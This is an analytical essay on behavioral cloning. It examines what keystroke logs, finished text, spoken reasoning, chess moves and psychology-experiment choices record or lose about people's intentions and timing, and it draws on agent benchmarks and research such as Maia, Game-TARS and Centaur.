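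Agents can instead learn calls from their own experience. *SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent work through a series of website tasks. After each run that appears successful, a language model examines short, overlapping stretches of it and turns the reusable ones into small programs. A program might open the account menu, click the address settings and wait for the form to load. The system tests each program by repeating the run with the program in place of the original steps, and keeps it only if the run still succeeds. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the method raised the success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, from 28.1% to 37.6% and reduced the average number of steps from 6.0 to 4.8.

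A designer could cut up recordings of people in the same way. The resulting calls would preserve what the person achieved, but the language model would have decided which steps belong together, and the person may have thought of them differently. By the data-processing inequality, the calls couldn't contain more information about the worker than the clicks did. A call that approves a refund without opening the request keeps about as much of the worker's behavior as the decision "approve" alone, and it gives the clone no occasion to look at the photo.

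### Whether screenshot agents can do continuous tasks

When Standard Intelligence introduced FDM-1, which works from video, the company argued that agents trained on annotated screenshots cannot use more than a few seconds of context, carry out long tasks, or do continuous work such as 3D modeling in Blender. In one demonstration, FDM-1 makes a gear in Blender by pulling out the faces of a polygon.

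The part about long tasks has not held up. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld, tests complete professional workflows, with operating the graphical interface as the main thing it evaluates. There are 108 of them, and the median time people need is about 1.6 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on the tasks that work offline, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Scores on the later version 2.1, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, are higher still:

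| Model | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks, partial credit |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

These scores include credit for partly completed tasks, so they don't mean that Fable 5.2 finishes nine workflows in ten. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists the earlier Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0 at 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% under strict scoring, in a run with modified tasks and grading.

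An older benchmark, OSWorld, allows a better comparison with OpenCUA. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) covers a corrected version of the original tasks and has a separate category for models that get no code actions and no list of the elements on the screen. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% there in August 2026, compared with 45.0% for OpenCUA's largest model in 2025. *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) puts the human success rate on the original tasks at about 72%. Evidently, an agent limited to screenshots and interface commands can do much ordinary desktop work.

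The objection about continuous tasks is stronger, and these scores provide little evidence about it because OSWorld 2.0 grades only the final state of the computer. Someone who pulls out a face in Blender watches the shape grow and stops when it looks right, whereas dragTo(x, y) fixes the endpoint before the movement starts. An agent can get around this by making several short drags with a screenshot after each, typing the distance into Blender, or writing a script. GPT-6 Astra scores 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, but OpenAI lists that result under professional work rather than computer use, so it is weak evidence about modeling with a mouse.

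Standard Intelligence's claim is therefore too strong if it means that these agents can't produce 3D models. It is much more plausible as a claim about cloning, because a list of commands doesn't record how the person steered the cursor. Even frequent screenshots between commands don't help when the speed of a movement affects the result. Some drawing programs, for example, make a brush stroke thinner when the hand moves faster. If a 0.2-second stroke and a 2-second stroke have the same start and end points, they become the same dragTo command, although they leave different lines on the canvas.

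### How much of the skill comes from imitation

The agents' high scores are limited evidence about what commands let a clone learn, because the agents did not learn mainly by copying people. OpenCUA's largest model reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified through supervised training alone, starting from a general model that scores 5.0%. But not all of this was imitation of people. Apart from the written reasoning, the training data included 8,000 runs by OpenAI's o3 working with another model, Jedi. *WebSTAR* (2025) describes a method that records an existing agent on live websites and inserts a thought before each action. A model trained this way is still a clone, but any hesitations and habits it picks up are those of another model.

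Outsiders can't tell how much each part of training contributed to the best models of late 2026. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 doesn't describe its training. The 41-point gap between OpenCUA and Claude Fable 5 could come from reinforcement learning, a stronger starting model, more data or all of these. In Player-1's Minecraft tests, reinforcement learning improved both sizes of model more than cloning did. Something similar may be true for office software, but that is a guess.

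Reinforcement learning can also involve a good deal of imitation. Dong and colleagues trained a small desktop agent by trial and error, but rewarded it for matching a reference sequence of actions and subtracted points for waiting and for repeating an action. Their agent has a wait command, intended for slow-loading pages, and a single command for entering a whole text. The waiting penalty applies even when a page is still loading. This reward would discourage the agent from pausing even if the people who made the reference sequence had paused.

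### A search that changes course

A search box shows how merging can remove the cause of an action as well as its timing. Suppose a worker wants to find the shop's rule on broken goods. She types "broken" into the search box of the help pages. A list of suggestions appears, and she sees that the shop calls this "damaged on arrival". After two seconds she selects her text with Ctrl+A, types the shop's phrase over it and presses Enter. There are two plausible ways to record this:

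| | Commands | What the screen shows before she types the final phrase |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt kept | write("broken"), hotkey(ctrl, a), write("damaged on arrival"), press(enter) | The word "broken" and the suggestions |
| First attempt deleted as unnecessary | write("damaged on arrival"), press(enter) | An empty search box |

The first version loses the two seconds of reading but keeps the reason for the change. A clone can learn from it that people adopt a different phrase when the suggestions use one. But this depends on which keys she pressed. If she had pressed Backspace six times instead of Ctrl+A, and each press counted as a step, none of the three screenshots that OpenCUA's model receives when predicting the final phrase would show the suggestions for "broken".

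The second version follows the annotators' rule, since the task can be completed without the first attempt. But the clone now has to predict "damaged on arrival" from an empty box. The recorder captured the suggestions and the editing removed them, so they have become an unobserved confounder, like the tail light that the drone's camera missed. If half of the shops in the training data use "damaged on arrival" and half use "faulty goods", and nothing else on the screen shows which one a shop uses, the clone can pick the right phrase only about half the time.

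A clone trained on recordings from only one shop would memorize the phrase and find the page faster than the worker did. It would do worse than the worker only after the shop renamed the page, because the worker would see the new name in the suggestions while the clone kept typing the old one.

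## Finished text and spoken reasoning as records of people

In the search-box example, the record kept the phrase that the worker typed but could lose the suggestions that led her to it. Most writing is a similar record, because it keeps the writer's final words but not the order in which she wrote them, the time she took or the versions she threw away. Language models clone such text directly. People can also say what they are thinking while their clicks and typing are recorded. Their words may capture reasons that no input log contains, provided those are the reasons they acted on.

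### Text as the behavior to copy

A language model predicts text one token at a time. Pretraining, the first stage of its training, is behavioral cloning with finished texts as the recordings:

minimize over θ:  Σ −log π_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here x_t is the token at position t. The text so far replaces the screen, and the next token replaces the key press. Finished text doesn't record timing, so there are no null actions, and a word that took the writer ten minutes to find counts as much as "the".

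The formula treats every page as if its author had written it straight through from the first word to the last. Suppose a researcher fills in a table of results and then writes the abstract, copying the figure of 83% from the table. In the published paper the abstract comes first, so the clone has to predict "83" before it has seen the table, which is an unobserved confounder at that point. The best the clone can do is spread its probability over plausible figures. If it later writes its own paper starting with the abstract, it will produce a plausible figure that isn't based on any table of results.

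### What a finished page leaves out

Writing researchers have long described writing as planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing, which people cycle through in no fixed order. They study it with keystroke loggers, most of which work inside programs such as Microsoft Word and suit short sessions. For *ScholaWrite*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension for Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers. Ten graduate students in computer science used it for four months while working on five real papers. Each log entry contains the text before and after an edit, the author and the time in milliseconds.

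| Paper | Words added | Words deleted | Deleted per 100 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,387 | 11,739 | 68 |
| 2 | 23,835 | 15,158 | 64 |
| 3 | 7,779 | 2,308 | 30 |
| 4 | 12,448 | 7,621 | 61 |
| 5 | 57,511 | 25,853 | 45 |
| All | 118,960 | 62,679 | 53 |

The students deleted about one word for every two they added, and none of those deletions appear in the data of a model trained on the published papers. Some of the deleted words were not rejected ideas, since a paragraph that someone cuts and pastes elsewhere may count as both deleted and added. The log is also incomplete, because some coauthors of every paper did not take part.

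Even this log is coarser than a record of single key presses. It has 61,504 entries, or nearly two added words per entry.

Some of the writing that disappears from the finished text comes close to stating the writer's intent. Before writing a paragraph, the students sometimes noted its main point in a comment, which the typesetting software leaves out of the finished document. Other deletions show authors checking their work. The log shows that one author went back to a correlation, found it wrong, and changed it from 0.78 to 0.68, but readers of the paper see only 0.68.

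Annotators labeled each edit with one of 15 intentions. Composing new text made up 57% of the edits, various kinds of revision about 25%, and planning about 10%. Organizing ideas made up only 0.5%, but Le and colleagues found that it tended to happen in longer, more focused stretches. This is another case of outweighed information, because training that gives every edit the same weight would put little pressure on a clone to learn how people organize their ideas, even with the full log.

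The labels are outside annotators' interpretations of the edits, not the writers' own accounts. On a sample of 1,000 entries, the annotators' agreement was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. That is respectable for such a task, but even people who could see every edit sometimes disagreed about its purpose.

Training on the log seems to teach models something about the writing process. General language models could imitate small surface edits but were poor at predicting what a writer would want to do next. After further training on the log, they predicted this better, and when they revised a text repeatedly, they alternated between planning, writing and revising in a more human-like way. The quality of their text still lagged. The log also covers only five papers, a very small sample compared with the number of finished papers on the web, so researchers have looked for ways to reconstruct the unrecorded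 process behind finished text.

### Restoring the process from the finished text

*Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (2024) describes one such method for computer programs, called LintSeq. It needs only finished code and a linter, a tool that checks code in a given language for errors without running it. LintSeq removes some lines from a finished program, then removes whatever the linter flags as broken as a result, and repeats this until nothing is left. Reversing these steps gives a sequence of edits that builds the program, and the code passes the linter after each edit. A model then trains on the edits, joined into a single string with a marker between them.

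On a set of short programming problems, with 50 attempts at each, small models trained on edits solved about 20 percentage points more of the problems than the same models trained on whole programs.

The programmer never made the edits that LintSeq generates. LintSeq can generate several edit sequences for each program because many histories could have produced the same finished file. Each edit only adds lines, because it reverses a deletion. A programmer who wrote a function, saw that it was too slow and replaced it would appear to have written the fast version from the start. The method can therefore teach a model to build programs in sensible steps, but not to abandon a bad approach.

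Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tried to restore the thinking instead of the edits. They regard a text X as the compressed result of a much longer thought process Z, and train a model on both:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z)

In words, the writer has a thought, Z, with some probability, and then writes the text with a probability that depends on Z. Nobody had recorded Z, so the team split mathematical web pages into passages of about eight sentences and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write the background knowledge and steps of reasoning that might lie behind each one. They then trained a much smaller model on the passages and thoughts together, putting each thought before or after its passage with equal probability. Putting it before teaches the model to think and then write, while putting it after teaches the model to infer thoughts from text.

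To test this, they trained several versions of the small model for 8 billion tokens each. All but one used the same 480 million tokens of original text. The scores are for competition problems (MATH) and school word problems (GSM8K).

| Training material | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| About 17 times as much original text, no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
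| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, with reasoning worked in | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Thoughts mixed with text they do not belong to | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Each passage with its own thought | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Much of the jump from 5.7% to 25.4% on MATH probably has little to do with recovering what the authors thought. Paraphrases that included GPT-4o-mini's reasoning already reached 19.4%, so about two thirds of the gain could come from learning from a stronger model's explanations. The last two rows give better evidence. Keeping each thought next to the passage it explains added 3 points on MATH and 13 on GSM8K, so the thoughts do help a model learn from the particular text they accompany.

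The team also reduced the role of the stronger model. After a start on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts for a separate, smaller set of pages, the small model wrote its own. It proposed four thoughts for each passage and gave each a weight:

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

The numerator of the weight is high when a thought is plausible in itself and makes the passage easy to predict. The denominator, q(Z | X), is the probability that the model generates that thought, so dividing by it corrects for thoughts the model generates too often. The method then picked one of the four thoughts at random, in proportion to their weights. A new model trained on the chosen thoughts and generated better ones, and the process repeated. MATH scores rose for at least three rounds, which a stronger teacher alone cannot explain.

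Even perfect inference of this kind would not recover an individual's thoughts. Suppose many support workers write the reply "We'll refund your kettle", 70% of them thinking of the photo and 30% thinking of their ratings, and the text doesn't show which. The best method would attach the photo to 70% of the replies and the rating to 30%, at random. The totals would be right, but 42% of the replies would have the wrong thought attached. Such errors hardly matter to Ruan and colleagues, who want a model that learns mathematics from less text, but they matter a great deal to someone who wants to know why a particular worker approved a particular refund.

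### Byrnes's argument about pretraining and imitation

People normally copy others partly because they want to. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining is fundamentally different because it turns observations directly into behavior. When the next letter in a training text is "a", the language model develops a tendency to write "a" in that situation. People don't turn observations into actions this way. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns to predict what they will see and hear, but to skateboard themselves they have to send commands to their own muscles, and there is no simple way to translate what they saw and heard into those commands. They'll make the effort only if they want to, so they may take up skateboarding if they admire the skateboarder or avoid it if they despise him.

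Text is a convenient action space because a web page is already in the form of the model's output, so pretraining needs no input log. Anyone who clones desktop work from video first has to find out which keys the person pressed.

A model whose copying doesn't depend on wanting can reproduce what people write without the intent behind it. Byrnes gives the example of a base model, one that has had only pretraining, that is asked what the largest island in Indonesia is. It may well continue with more trivia questions, because on a web page the question could be part of a quiz. People who ask it usually want an answer, but the model has learned how pages continue, and later training has to teach it to treat the question as a request.

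Byrnes estimates that 99% of current models' competence comes from imitation. In an illustration with made-up numbers, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after all later training. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the increase. This scale somewhat overstates pretraining's contribution, since a user would notice only the improvement from 0.1% to 30%. Byrnes acknowledges that his rule of thumb may stop holding as reinforcement learning grows. He is more concerned about safety, because he thinks that models built on human text inherit much of people's ordinary decency and that systems whose abilities come from reinforcement learning would not.

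One objection is that people also imitate without wanting to, as when they pick up an accent. Byrnes counts unconscious motives as wanting, which covers this case but makes his claim about people hard to test. His description of the model is better supported, and it applies to every behavioral clone, whether it copies letters or key presses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, objects to calling this imitation because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. The researcher writing her abstract, for example, only had to copy 83% from a table, while the model has to guess it. Byrnes answers that Yudkowsky is thinking of human prediction, in which someone expects an event and separately decides what to do about it. The two positions are compatible, because the model's training task is harder than the writer's and the model still turns its prediction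 straight into output.

Levoso, a commenter in a later discussion with Byrnes, raises a different objection. People can invent things, so a model that can't is imitating them badly, and its failure is not an argument against imitation itself. This objection is reasonable, and the writing logs suggest one reason for the bad imitation. A published paper presents a result in its final order, with the failed attempts removed. If a model learns only from such papers, it may have trouble with discovery because of what they leave out. Training on more complete records could test this, but ScholaWrite covers only the writing and not the research that came before it.

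### Thoughts alongside actions

Language can also be a second stream in a recording of other behavior. Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune (2023) tried this early on in *Thought Cloning*. Their agent moves through a small grid world of rooms, doors and keys and follows written missions. At each step it first writes a thought and then chooses an action that depends on the thought. In simplified form, the objective is:

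minimize over θ:  Σ [ −α log π_θ(z_t | m, o_1 … o_t, z_1 … z_(t−1)) − log π_θ(a_t | m, o_1 … o_t, z_t) ]

The mission is m, the thought at step t is z_t, and α sets the weight of the thoughts relative to the actions. Without the first term, this would be ordinary behavioral cloning with an extra internal stage.

The agent learned faster than an ordinary clone and coped better with unfamiliar situations. A network of the same design that did not have to imitate the thoughts did worse, so the thoughts themselves had helped. (Some later Minecraft agents write an abstracted action, such as "mine this log", in the place of a thought.)

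These thoughts came from a scripted program, not from people. The program solved the missions, and the researchers translated its internal state into short sentences. If a sentence was about opening a door to explore, that was the program's actual reason for its next move. Hu and Clune suggested that videos of people talking while they act could supply human thoughts in bulk, but what a person says in those videos may not be the cause of what they do.

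ByteDance's *Game-TARS* collected human thoughts on a large scale with a think-aloud protocol, in which people say what they are thinking while they do a task. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Software records the screen, the keyboard and mouse, and the player's voice at the same time. Players must give their thoughts for at least three key moments a minute.
2. A speech recognition model turns the audio into text.
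3. A language model removes noise from the text and makes it more logically consistent.
4. Software moves each thought in time, so that it lines up with the later action to which its meaning is most closely related.

The model chooses an action every 50 to 100 milliseconds, so three thoughts a minute is about one for every 200 to 400 actions. ByteDance's team considers this sparseness natural, because a player's state of mind hardly changes while she holds down a key. Each recording must also begin with a plan and end with a summary. The team selected 500 games that require reasoning for this part of the training data, which contains 127 billion tokens.

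The usual alternative to recording a player's spoken reasoning is to record only her actions and have a model add the reasoning later. *Game-TARS* calls it "nearly impossible" to reconstruct accurately what a player was thinking at the time. The data-processing inequality supports this, since a reconstruction made from the recorded actions cannot add information about her thoughts, while a recording of her voice can.

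ByteDance's own practice is less strict than this position. The training data also include 45 billion tokens of recordings to which a model added reasoning afterward. In a later stage of training, the team found both the spoken and the generated thoughts too abstract to guide the next action precisely, so it used the agent's own thoughts, filtered and then rewritten by a language model. The team compared different amounts of thinking but did not compare spoken thoughts with generated ones, so its experiments don't show how much the players' spoken thoughts contributed.

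### Reasons that a model writes afterward

OpenCUA relies entirely on reasoning that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote after people had acted. Claude worked from the goal of the task, the earlier steps, the screenshot and the action the person had taken. For mouse actions, a red marker showed the spot and an enlarged image showed the area around it. Claude already had the action, so it only had to write reasoning that would lead to it.

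Wang and colleagues compared short explanations with longer ones that also included a review of earlier steps and a check for mistakes. The longer ones raised the success rate on OSWorld from 11.5% to 15.3%. They also compared a model trained only on examples in which a thought comes before the action with one trained on a mixture, in which some examples had only a sentence stating the action and others also began with a description of the screen. The mixture raised the success rate from 13.1% to 18.5%.

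Most of the benefit remained when the trained model did not write out its reasoning during the test. It succeeded in 16.9% of tasks, compared with 18.5% when it reasoned before acting. (Describing the screen first lowered the rate to 17.6%, apparently because the description drew in irrelevant details.) Training on actions alone had produced only 4.4%, although that recipe differed in other respects too. The explanations therefore seem to help mainly during training. A sentence about sending the approved refund, for example, gives the purpose of a click that would otherwise be recorded only as click(912, 640).

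These gains are consistent with ByteDance's claim, which is about whether the explanations are accurate, while OSWorld measures whether they are useful. A plausible reason for clicking Send teaches a model what the button does, even if the worker clicked it for a different reason. The explanations also pass on some of Claude's knowledge of software, as GPT-4o-mini's thoughts passed on some of its knowledge of mathematics.

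If the refund worker approves a late request for fear of a bad rating, a model that sees only the screen and the click will most likely write that the photo proves the damage. A clone trained on this explanation will keep approving late requests even if the shop abolishes its ratings and the worker becomes stricter. If the worker had said aloud "I don't want another one-star review," the clone would have had a chance to learn that the approvals depended on the ratings.

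### Whether people know their own reasons

People may not state the real reasons for their choices, and may not even know them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) made the best-known case for this doubt in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, passersby in a store judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left, so position clearly influenced them. When asked for their reasons, they talked about the knit or the weave. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it.

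Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and instead infer a plausible cause, much as an observer would. They cited studies in which outsiders who only read a description of the situation gave the same reasons as the participants. People can still be right about their reasons, but mainly when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible.

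This finding is a reason to doubt that spoken thoughts are worth paying for. If a worker explains his choice as an outsider would, recording him adds little to the log, and a language model can write the same explanation from the log for much less money.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that whether people can report their thinking accurately depends on what they are asked to report, and when. In their account, people can report what is in short-term memory, the few things they are currently attending to. Saying these things aloud while they work may slow them down but should not change the course of their thinking. Right after a short task, they can still report much of what was in short-term memory. People who have to explain why they acted, or describe something they would not normally notice, must work out an answer, which can change how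 they carry out the task. Nisbett and Wilson's participants had mostly answered "why" questions afterward, about influences they might never have attended to.

Later evidence supports the distinction. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud left people's performance practically unchanged, while having to describe or explain what they were doing improved it. Both took extra time. For the refund worker, the distinction looks roughly like this:

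| What he says | When | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| "Thirty-three days… there's a photo" | While he decides | That he considered the date and the photo |
| "I saw the date, then the photo" | Right after he clicks Send | The same, because the task was short |
| "I approved it because of the photo" | When someone asks him why | What he thinks would justify approving it |
| "I mostly go by the photo" | A week later | His general picture of how he works |

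The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, and Ericsson and Simon did not claim that people can observe causes. A worker who mentions the date and the photo while deciding gives good evidence that he considered both, but he doesn't show that the photo determined his decision. His fear of a rating may have determined it, and if he never noticed that fear, a think-aloud protocol would not capture it.

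A clone's designer can still learn more from the spoken words by comparing them with the workers' decisions. If workers who mention the photo approve late requests only when there is a photo, what they say predicts what they do, and the designer does not have to rely on their explanations alone.

ByteDance's protocol meets Ericsson and Simon's main condition because players speak while they play. Asking for three key moments a minute is less ideal, because players have to judge which moments count and may give explanations just to fill the quota when little is going through their minds. The protocol will probably work better for puzzle games than for shooters. Practiced movements need little attention, so a skilled player who dodges a shot may have nothing to report about how she did it.

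Players who paused to speak in these recordings may have been thinking, or they may have already finished thinking and been putting the result into words. Ericsson and Simon's account would predict the second for thoughts that did not start out as words. A clone trained on such recordings could learn to pause where a commentator does instead of where a silent player would.

### What happens to the words before training

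Suppose the shop asks its worker to think aloud, and treats the audio as ByteDance does. The refund might change like this:

| Stage | Words on record | Time |
|---|---|---|
| What he says | "No, that's past thirty… oh, there's a photo. Hm. Okay, yes." | 0.6 to 3.8 seconds |
| After cleanup | "The request is late, but the photo shows the damage, so I will approve it." | 0.6 to 3.8 seconds |
| After relocation | The same sentence | 4.55 seconds, as he presses Y |

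The cleanup removes the moment when he changed his mind. Software that applies backspaces could have erased the abandoned "no" from the typed record, and here a language model deletes it to make the reasoning logically consistent. What remains is closer to a justification than to a train of thought. It is also closer to what Claude would have written from the screenshot, so the recording, which costs more than Claude's reconstruction, loses some of its advantage.

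The relocation removes the delay between thought and action. In the original audio, the worker notices the photo a few seconds before he types. In the training data, the whole thought appears with the first letter of the answer. ByteDance has a good reason to do this, because a model learns more easily how a thought leads to an action when the two are next to each other. But the data no longer shows how long the worker took to decide, so a clone can't learn that from it.

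The later step keeps only thoughts that lead to the player's real action, so thoughts that point straight to that action are the most likely to pass. But people also consider options that they then reject. If a candidate thought about the 30-day limit makes refusal look sensible, the agent will probably predict "no" from it. The filter then discards the thought, although the worker may have had exactly this thought before he noticed the photo.

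An engineer who keeps the original audio and its timestamps can undo the cleanup and the relocation. She could also test whether the worker's voice was worth recording by training one clone on his own words and another on reasons that a model wrote from the same screenshots and clicks, then comparing how well each predicts his decisions after the shop changes a rule. If the clone trained on his own words predicts better, those words contain something about his reasons that the log does not.

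## Moves, choices and plans as actions

A decision-level action records only the option a person took, such as "Approve" in the refund example. It leaves out the movements that carried out the choice and the thinking behind it, whereas thinking aloud adds words to the log. Chess players have long kept records of decisions alone, and online chess sites now store them for billions of games.

A chess move is a starting square and a destination square, plus a choice of piece when a pawn reaches the far end of the board. Anyone who has the moves can replay the whole game, but the record doesn't show whether the player dragged the piece or clicked twice, or which other moves she considered.

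### Predicting the move a person will make

Chess programs have long been stronger than any person, and websites weaken them for human opponents, usually by limiting how many moves ahead they look. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found that this doesn't make them play like people. Versions of the program Stockfish chose the same move as the human player 33% to 41% of the time, and the strongest version generally predicted even weak players' moves best.

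Their own model, Maia, is a set of nine networks, each trained to predict moves from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band. (A lead of 200 rating points means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time.) At their best, the networks correctly predicted 51% to 53% of moves, and each did best on players close to its own band. Letting Maia look ahead before choosing a move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

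*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that receives both players' ratings. The separate networks' predictions were often inconsistent, for instance that players find the right move at one level, miss it at the next and find it again at the one above. The probability assigned to the correct move rose steadily with skill in only 1% of sampled positions for the original Maia, against 27% for Maia-2.

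Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced the next version, Maia-3, and compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast online games:

| Model | Parameters | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating band | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
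| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

In June 2026, *Matilda* (2026) still described Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves. In November, *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) reported slightly higher accuracy, 57.9% against 57.5%, for a model of the same size on newer games selected in the same way.

Even a perfect clone would fall far short of 100%, so these figures are better than they look for six years of work. If 60% of players choose one move in a position and 40% choose another, the best single guess is right 60% of the time. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adds that the same amateur may choose differently when the same position comes up again. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for weaker players levels off at around 50%, because their play is simple but inconsistent. Strong players' moves are more consistent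 but harder to understand, so larger networks help more in predicting them.

Earlier moves also help a model predict what a player will do next. When Monroe and colleagues gave a small version of Maia-3 the last seven positions, its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, mostly because it predicted weaker players better. Tang and colleagues had left earlier positions out of Maia-2 because they thought the effect on people was small. Apart from a few technical rules, the current position contains everything a player needs to find a good move, but Monroe and colleagues think the history reveals something about the player. A person who has spent three moves bringing pieces toward the enemy king probably has a plan, and will probably continue it even if another move would now be better. The sequence of moves therefore contains part of the intent that a single move leaves out.

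### Thinking time and the clock

Online chess sites also store how long each move took. Allie, a model from Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, predicts this time as well as the move. It treats a game as a text in which the moves are the words, and its training objective for one game is:

minimize over θ:  Σ [ −log π_θ(m_i | m_1, …, m_(i−1)) + (t̂_i − t_i)² + (v̂_i − v)² ]

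The first term is ordinary behavioral cloning of the move m_i. In the second, t_i is the number of seconds the player thought and t̂_i is the model's prediction. In the third, v is the result of the game, which the model also predicts. Allie can also resign, which counts as another move.

Its predicted times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. Zhang and colleagues then used them to decide how far Allie should look ahead. Before each move, the program simulated a number of possible continuations proportional to the predicted thinking time, so a position where people think for ten seconds got five times as many as one where they think for two. They tested this online in thousands of games against people of very different strengths:

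| Version of Allie | Moves predicted correctly | Average gap between its strength and its opponents' | Strength against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No looking ahead | 55.7% | 127 points | 2136 |
| Same amount for every move | 55.9% | 80 points | 2318 |
| More where people think longer | 55.9% | 49 points | 2528 |

Predicting thinking time made Allie a much better match for strong opponents without improving its prediction of individual moves. This makes sense because Allie learned from people only where to think. It uses the time to run a standard computer search, which may consider quite different moves from the ones a person would. Some opponents also complained that it thought too long when there was only one reasonable move.

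Thinking time is part of a player's behavior, so it belongs in the action space. She also sees the time left on the clock, which makes it an observation, but most chess clones have never received it. The training data for the Maia models even excludes positions once a player has under 30 seconds left. Dziwniel and Lu kept these positions and trained two nearly identical networks. One received the time control, both players' remaining time and the time spent on the last eight half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). The other received zeros in place of these inputs.

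| Share of starting time left | Accuracy gained from time inputs | Players' average thinking time | Predicted with time inputs | Predicted without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 0.58 points | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.2 s |
| 20–50% | 0.81 points | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.5 s |
| 5–20% | 1.15 points | 2.4 s | 2.5 s | 4.2 s |
| Under 5% | 2.45 points | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 3.1 s |

The gain across all positions was only 0.73 points. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reported a larger gain of 2.38 points for a smaller model and slower games.

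Accuracy understates the difference between the networks, because the one without time inputs made too few mistakes. In positions where players had almost run out of time, the players blundered 11.6% of the time, the network with time inputs 11.4%, and the network without them 9.5%. Dziwniel and Lu then gave the network with time inputs the same positions but a false clock that showed plenty of time, and its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. Because only the clock had changed, this is strong evidence that the network had learned how time pressure affects people's play. A clone that never sees the clock averages over hurried and unhurried players, so it plays too well in positions where people are rushed.

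Without a time log, a designer could probably estimate only roughly from the moves how long people thought. Dziwniel and Lu's network predicts a separate time for every possible move, so in the same position it can predict a short time for a forced recapture and a long one for a risky sacrifice. Its average error was 2.33 seconds when it was given the player's move, and 2.43 seconds when it averaged over the moves the player might make. Knowing the move therefore adds very little to a prediction of thinking time based on the position and the clock.

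### Ten million choices from psychology experiments

Psychologists also record decisions in this bare form. In a typical experiment, someone chooses between two slot machines a hundred times, and the data are a list of choices and winnings. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 such experiments as plain text, including the instructions, the events and the keys people pressed. The collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and 10.7 million choices. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on it and called the result Centaur.

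The training is behavioral cloning with a restriction on which words count:

minimize over θ:  Σ −r_t log π_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here x_t is a piece of text, and r_t is 1 if that text is a person's response and 0 otherwise. The model's input includes the instructions and the outcomes, but the loss counts only its predictions of choices. Training left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones.

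Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. The scores are average penalties per choice, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
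| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A penalty of 0.44 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. The new story in the second row replaced spaceships with magic carpets.

In the spaceship task, some people learn which ship usually goes to which planet and plan with that knowledge, while others repeat whatever choice was rewarded last time. When Centaur played the task on its own, with its own choices fed back to it, some runs followed the first strategy, some the second, and some a mixture. Nobody had labeled the strategies, but a clone trained on choices can learn both because they produce different patterns over a series of choices, even though a single choice would often fit either.

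Choices also contain some information about how long people take. In the preprint, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, used Hick's law, according to which response time rises in a straight line with the entropy of the response:

H = −Σ p log p,  summed over the options

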